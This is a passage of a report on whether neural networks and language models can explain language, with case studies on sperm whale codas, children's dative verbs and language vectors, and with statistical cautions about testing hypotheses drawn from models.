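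One of their examples is the three-body problem. Physicists have no general formula for the paths of three bodies that attract each other, but a neural network can predict these paths well. Nobody proposes to replace Newton's laws with the network. Piantadosi's own example was a network that determines whether gravity weakens with distance or with the square of distance. They reply that both of those hypotheses come from physics and the network only helps to choose between them.

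Others doubt that readability is so important. According to Suzuki and Sugawara, Ambridge and Blything argue that large language models are better than traditional theories at predicting which verbs speakers accept in which sentences. On this view, language, like a financial market, may be too complex for a short theory, and preferring elegant theories could mislead linguists. That may be true of some parts of language, but a linguist who adopted a network for this reason would gain predictions about verbs without learning why speakers accept some sentences and reject others.

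Chesi thinks the two sides often disagree about which level of a system has to be intelligible. Critics usually attack trained models, whose billions of weights are unreadable, but an architecture can be described in a few pages. Chesi compares a trained model to an adult's knowledge of a language and the architecture to a child's ability to acquire one, which generative linguists distinguish in people. He would also measure how short a theory is instead of appealing to "genuine explanation".

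Chomsky offered a pair of small grammars as a case where size fails to identify the better explanation:

| | First grammar | Second grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Longer rule | X → Y W B | X → B W Y |
| Shorter rule | X → Y W | X → Y W |

Both grammars have two rules and the same number of symbols, but only the first expresses that B is optional, like *in the library* in *read a book in the library*. Chesi replies that the first grammar can be shortened to one rule, X → Y W (B), because both of its rules begin with Y W. The second can't be shortened this way, so the size of the compressed grammar does identify the better explanation.

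Thomas Graf objects to this measure because, with a large enough corpus, the length of the grammar becomes negligible compared with how well it fits. Perfors and colleagues ran into the same effect when they counted every repeated sentence, and their preferred grammar lost. Chesi proposes comparing theories on a few carefully chosen contrasts instead of on more text. That seems sensible, but the choice of contrasts could favour one theory.

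For the researcher who has found S, the dispute matters less than it first appears. She hypothesizes that speakers represent several constructions with one kind of dependency, and anyone can read that hypothesis. Because she isn't proposing billions of weights as a theory, Kodner and colleagues' complaint about black boxes doesn't apply to her, but their argument about the two clocks still does.

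Whether researchers can usually extract a readable description from a network is an empirical question. *How Can Deep Neural Networks Inform Theory in Psychological Science?* argues that enthusiasts and sceptics both wrongly assume that the inner workings of networks can't be described in psychological terms, and reviews recent work suggesting that they can. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* is more cautious and expects the answer to be a matter of degree, for brains as well as networks. A short description of a network's grammar that predicted its choices on new sentences almost perfectly would be a serious problem for the sceptics. If such descriptions kept covering only a few constructions, and the rest of the networks' behaviour depended on countless small effects, that would support the view that language has no short theory.

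### Which position suits which claim

Many of these positions are compatible because they concern different kinds of claims. The table matches them to the four kinds distinguished at the start of the report.

| Claim about | What finding S can support | Position it relies on | What is still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A corpus or one language | The text has a regularity that S captures | Ladyman and Nefdt on modal structure | Tests on other text from the same language |
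| Variation among languages | An architecture favours grammars with S | Baroni on architectures as theories | Tests on many unrelated languages |
| What learners can acquire | Learners could acquire S without a bias specific to language | Suzuki and Sugawara on minimal models | A learner with credible input |
| The minds of speakers | Speakers may use S | Futrell and Mahowald on model systems | Evidence that speakers and the model share the mechanism |

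Ladyman and Nefdt consider language models good models of corpora and decent models of learning under idealized conditions, and they are cautiously optimistic about them as models of language itself. The claim about corpora needs qualifying for commercial chatbots, because developers adjust them after the initial training using people's ratings of their answers. A structure found in a chatbot may therefore not come from the text it was first trained on.

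To explain variation among languages, a neural architecture has to compete with theories that rule out some kinds of language. In Minimalism, Chomsky's current framework, agreement depends on phrase structure, so Kodner and colleagues can predict that no language makes the verb agree with whichever noun comes third. An architecture would support a comparable prediction if it reliably failed to learn such a language, or learned it much more slowly. The studies of impossible languages test whether this happens, and so far their results conflict.

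Networks have the clearest advantage over other evidence in testing claims about learning, because nobody can raise a child on a selected set of sentences. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, argues that researchers could constrain theories of both acquisition and competence by controlling what a model learns from and then intervening on its internal states. Competence is Chomsky's term for a speaker's knowledge of language, as opposed to performance, what the speaker says.

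Dupre, whose argument Ladyman and Nefdt discuss, raises a further problem for claims about minds, which is that performance differs from competence by more than noise. People drop the subject in sentences like *Met Poppy at the office*, and they never produce the endlessly nested sentences their grammar may allow. A network trained on such text could accurately represent patterns that aren't part of the speaker's grammar. Ladyman and Nefdt answer that text must provide some evidence of competence, or most of computational linguistics would be irrelevant to competence, but they agree that predicting words is unlikely to reveal the underlying mechanisms.

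S could therefore be a real regularity of English text that comes from how people plan sentences, remember them or choose what to say. To attribute S to speakers' grammar, a linguist needs a sentence that speakers would judge one way because of their grammar and another way because of those other influences.

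## Checking a hypothesis drawn from a model against independent data

A researcher can also treat a structure found in a model as a source of hypotheses, without claiming that speakers have it, and test those hypotheses on data the model wasn't trained on. The new data then provide the evidence, so the argument doesn't depend on the doubtful inference from model to speaker. The model doesn't have to be interpretable or resemble a human, as long as it yields hypotheses worth testing.

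Suppose one in ten of a linguist's own hunches is true. Her experiment detects 80% of true effects and gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect. A positive result then makes a hunch 64% likely to be true. If one in three of the hypotheses she gets from a network is true, the same result makes such a hypothesis 89% likely. The experiment works the same way in both cases, but the network's hypotheses are more likely to be true before the test. The calculation fails if she tests a hypothesis on the data that suggested it, because those data still contain any pattern produced by chance or faulty equipment.

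### A network trained on whale clicks

Sperm whales exchange codas, which are series of clicks lasting less than two seconds. Biologists classify codas by the number and timing of the clicks. The 1+1+3 coda, for example, has two slow clicks followed by three quick ones. Different clans use different codas, but nobody knows whether a coda refers to anything. In *Approaching an unknown communication system by latent space exploration and causal inference*, Beguš, Leban and Gero (2023) looked for other properties that might matter to the whales, using a generative adversarial network of the kind Beguš had developed for speech.

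The researchers trained the model on 2,209 codas of the five most common types, recorded off the Caribbean island of Dominica. The generator received 95 random numbers and a five-bit code that it had to encode in the sound. They reasoned that, with so few bits, the generator would use them for the properties that matter most in a convincing coda. They then raised one bit at a time from −1 to 12.5, kept the other four at zero, and generated 2,500 codas at each step. They measured the number of clicks, the spacing and regularity of the clicks, their average frequency, and how much the frequency varied within a coda.

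Bit 1 mainly controlled the number of clicks. As clicks were added, it also made the rhythm more regular. Real codas show the same pattern, although none in the training data had more than five clicks. Bit 0 controlled the average frequency. Above the training range, each one-unit increase in bit 0 raised the average frequency by about 129 hertz, while the other bits changed it by between −15 and +11 hertz. Bit 3 stood out for its effect on how much the frequency varied. Biologists already considered the number and timing of clicks important, but the two frequency properties were new.

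This alone is weak evidence about whales. Bit 0 went no higher than 1 in training, but its effect on frequency became distinct only at around 5. In the published version, Beguš, Leban and Gero (2026) say they don't claim causation in whales and that single bits are not strictly identifiable. They also trained a second network with six bits and a different seed, and again found one bit that tracked the number of clicks. The main text does not report the same check for frequency. But these weaknesses would matter little if independent recordings confirmed the suggestion.

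Beguš and a different group of co-authors, including Sprouse, then analysed 1,375 real codas in *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas* (2025). The recordings came from whales wearing tags with underwater microphones. The researchers removed the gaps between clicks, which made the frequencies easier to compare, and found two patterns. Some codas had a single formant below 10 kilohertz, at 5,780 hertz on average, which they named the a-coda vowel. Others had two, at 3,757 and 6,579 hertz, which they named the i-coda vowel. Their sample from ten whales contained 724 a-coda vowels and 397 i-coda vowels. In some codas the formants also rose or fell, and the researchers called these diphthongs.

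In 78% of codas, every click had the same pattern. If each click's pattern were independent of the others, in the proportions above, only about 12% of five-click codas would have a single pattern throughout. But anything that changes slowly, such as the whale's depth, would also make clicks within two seconds of each other alike. Better evidence comes from whales that switched between the two patterns in consecutive codas only seconds apart.

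The formant averages are less secure than they look, because Beguš and colleagues tried many settings of the analysis software and, for each whale, kept those that best matched labels one of them had assigned by hand. The 80% to 100% agreement between software and labels partly results from that selection. *how articulate are the whales*, a sceptical reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, varied the settings of a simpler method that counts peaks in each click. However, more than half of the combinations left at least 90% of the counts unchanged, which the reanalysis's author had not expected.

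### Whether whales have vowels

Beguš and colleagues base their use of the word "vowel" on how whales produce the sounds. In human speech, the vocal folds produce pulses, which are filtered by the vocal tract, whose shape determines the formants. The researchers propose that a whale's phonic lips produce the pulses and an air sac in its head filters them. They call the terminology "analogical and not taxonomic" and acknowledge that human vowels distinguish words, whereas nobody has shown that codas do anything similar. Beguš went further in a university press release by Spowart, saying that the finding "suggests a complexity that approaches human language".

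In Science News' *AI eavesdropped on whale chatter. It may have helped find something new* (2025), the marine biologist Luke Rendell called the comparison "completely nonsense", since there is no evidence that whales respond to the difference. He also suspects that the patterns are an artifact, because each click consists of several pulses, and overlapping pulses can create ripples in the recorded frequencies. Stephanie King, another marine biologist, thinks the patterns may reflect how alert the animal is. Shane Gero, who co-wrote the whale studies, agrees that they might encode emotional state.

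These explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Frequency follows depth | They correlate at 0.59, but both patterns occur at various depths |
| Position of the microphone | Two tags record different patterns | For 17 codas recorded by two tags, the recordings matched almost fully |
| Alertness | The pattern follows the whale's activity | Gero's team is collecting data on activity |
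| Communication | Whales respond differently to the two patterns | None |

Rendell's ripples would also have a predictable spacing, because two copies of a sound that arrive a time τ apart produce peaks 1/τ apart in frequency. The first two pulses of a click are about 3.1 milliseconds apart, which would put the peaks about 320 hertz apart. The two formants are about 2,800 hertz apart, which would require a delay of only 0.35 milliseconds. Overlap between those two pulses therefore doesn't seem to explain the pattern, although an echo with a much shorter delay could.

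*how articulate are the whales* proposes that the pattern comes from an echo off the air sac inside the whale's head. It argues that whales can't control the pattern because no muscle is fast enough to reshape a click that lasts about five milliseconds. Several commenters reply, and seem to be right, that the whale only has to adjust its head between clicks or codas, which leaves far more time. An echo off the air sac would also be part of the sound the whale makes, not a recording artifact.

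A bigger problem is that the second study was not an independent test. The same project recorded both the training codas and the measured codas, using tags off Dominica between 2014 and 2018, so many codas probably appear in both sets. Any fault in the recordings would have affected both the network and the measurements. Beguš and colleagues also took from the network only the suggestion that frequency matters, and they identified the two categories afterwards by inspecting the recordings. They call this work a "post hoc" analysis of the clue from the network, but they conclude that their technique "predicted a previously unknown fact that was later confirmed". That conclusion is too strong, because the prediction was vague and the test data were so close to the training data.

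*The phonology of sperm whale coda vowels* (Beguš, Dąbkowski and colleagues, 2026), a third study, doesn't solve this. It reports that the two patterns interact with the traditional coda types, as vowels interact with other properties of speech, but its data again came from Dominica in 2014 to 2018, according to ScienceAlert's *scientists found human speech like patterns in sperm whale clicks*. Beguš told Science News that his team had found the same patterns in other laboratories' recordings, made with different equipment, but had not yet published the result. Those recordings would be a much better test of whether the patterns are real. To find out whether the patterns mean anything, researchers would have to observe how whales react to them.

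### A prediction about children's verbs

In *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models*, Misra and Kim (2024) use language models as model systems to decide which experiments on children are worth running. They planned from the start to test the resulting hypotheses separately from the model.

One example is the English dative. Speakers can say *Mikaylah gave a treat to Luna* or *Mikaylah gave Luna a treat*, but many verbs allow only one construction. *I donated the library the book* sounds wrong, and so does *He wished luck to me*. Children often hear a new verb in one construction and extend it to the other. Linguists want to know which clues children use to decide when they can do this. There are many possible clues and few available children, so testing every combination in a laboratory is impractical.

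Misra and Kim trained language models on speech to children, ordered by the children's ages. The models had to handle basic English grammar, distinguish verbs like *donate* from verbs like *deliver*, recognize a new word as a verb, and reproduce the results of two earlier experiments with children. Each model then learned an invented verb from a single sentence, such as *She pilked the ball to mommy*. Misra and Kim measured the probability it gave to sentences with *pilk* in the other construction, such as *She pilked mommy the ball*. They repeated this with different training sentences, varying whether the thing and the recipient were animate, definite, long or expressed as pronouns. The verb appeared in only one training sentence each time, so any difference in the results had to come from that sentence.

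The simulations led to two hypotheses. The first is that children's willingness to extend a verb depends on whether the order of the two phrases matches their prominence in the conversation. The more prominent phrase, *me*, comes first in *She pilked me the ball* and last in *She pilked the ball to me*. The second hypothesis is that this match matters more for the phrase directly after the verb.

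Neither hypothesis has been tested with children yet, according to a version of Misra and Kim's paper that cites work from 2026. The paper includes designs for the experiments. If children behave as predicted, the finding will stand even if the models learn verbs completely differently from children. Researchers will have less reason to use these models to choose experiments on verbs if the predictions are wrong.

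Misra and Kim know of few earlier studies that used neural models to generate hypotheses about human language. One is the study Baroni worked on, which used a network's internal units to predict where people would make agreement errors. Misra and Kim found no earlier work that set out to generate new hypotheses about how children acquire language.

### Family trees that follow grammar

Sometimes a rival explanation fits the original result equally well, and researchers notice only when they compare the two explanations directly. For example, *Continuous multilinguality with language vectors* (2016) reports vectors that a network learned to represent 990 languages, like the vectors in the typology study. Clustering the vectors of the Germanic languages gave a tree that closely matched their family history, although English joined the West Germanic languages in some runs and the North Germanic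 ones in others. The network seemed to have recovered how the languages were related by descent.

But related languages also tend to have similar grammar, which could produce the same tree. Johannes Bjerva and colleagues tested the two explanations in 2019. They learned the vectors from English translations of text in other European languages, so each vector could reflect only the traces that the original language left in the English. They compared distances between vectors with distances in the family tree and with differences in sentence structure, measured on dependency trees. Structural similarity explained the distances between vectors better than descent did, as *Probing Multilingual BERT for Genetic and Typological Signals* (2020) and *Rediscovering the Slavic Continuum in Representations Emerging from Neural Models* (2020) report.

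Some invented correlations show how this can happen. Suppose distances between vectors correlate at 0.5 with family distance and at 0.8 with structural distance, and the last two correlate with each other at 0.6. The partial correlation between vectors and family, which holds structure constant, is

(0.5 − 0.8 × 0.6) / √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.6²)) = 0.04

The partial correlation between vectors and structure, holding language family constant, is still 0.72. A researcher who calculated only the 0.5 correlation between vectors and family would have reported that the vectors reflect descent.

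The first interpretation has persisted. *Self-Supervised Lexical Representation Learning for Fast, Large-Scale Phylogenetic Inference* (2026) still lists Bjerva and colleagues among those who found a genetic signal. They did find one in the simple correlation, but they explained it by grammar.

Other vectors may still contain traces of languages' shared history. *Probing Multilingual BERT for Genetic and Typological Signals* compared languages by their words for the same concepts. The distances between languages varied more for some concepts than for others, in line with established rankings of how slowly words for each concept change. Shared history would explain this pattern, while similar grammar gives no obvious reason to expect it.

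Some language pairs also make better tests than others. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) extracted vectors for 19 languages from a Llama model and found that Hindi and Urdu were the closest pair. These languages are close relatives with nearly the same grammar, so the result could reflect either shared ancestry or similar grammar. Bulgarian and Greek, which were also close in some of the data, are more useful because they belong to different branches of Indo-European but share many grammatical features after centuries of contact.

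### Fixing the prediction and counting the search

The researcher should write down her prediction, and the result that would count against it, before she looks at the new data. Cordivari (2026), in *Calibrating exchange-level claims about sperm whale codas against surrogates*, did this for two earlier claims about the timing of codas: that whales smoothly change the duration of their codas during an exchange, and that they add an extra click at the edges of a sequence. He predicted that neither claim would survive stricter controls. The claim about smooth changes held up, but the claim about the extra click did not meet his criterion.

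Cordivari then tested whether whales coordinate these changes with each other. The tempo deviations of nearby codas from different whales correlated at 0.30. But artificial data in which the whales had no influence on each other produced the same correlation, so the 0.30 is no evidence of coordination. Because Cordivari used the original study's recordings, his tests can't detect faults in them. Registering a prediction prevents a researcher from adjusting it to fit the results, but she still needs new data to rule out such faults.

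She should also report how many latent dimensions she searched. In the first whale study, five bits and five measured properties gave 25 combinations. If each independently had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 72%. Beguš and colleagues looked for the bit that stood out, and one of five bits will always have the largest effect. Retraining the network several times and checking whether one bit controls frequency each time would show whether the result is more than a product of that selection.

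The problem is far worse in a language model. Suppose a researcher has vectors for 50 languages, each with 1,000 numbers that are pure noise, and looks for the position in the vectors whose values best match some property of grammar. The best match will typically have a correlation of about 0.46. A single position chosen in advance would correlate that strongly by chance less than once in a thousand tries. A weighted sum of all the positions can match the property perfectly, because the researcher has 1,000 weights to adjust and only 50 languages to fit.

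A researcher who tries many dimensions can correct for chance matches by demanding stronger evidence, for example by dividing the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of dimensions she tried. But researchers rarely keep count of every layer, property and setting they looked at. It is safer to search freely in one set of languages, choose a single direction, and test it once in another set. The second set should come from different language families, since a chance match in Spanish could easily recur in Portuguese.
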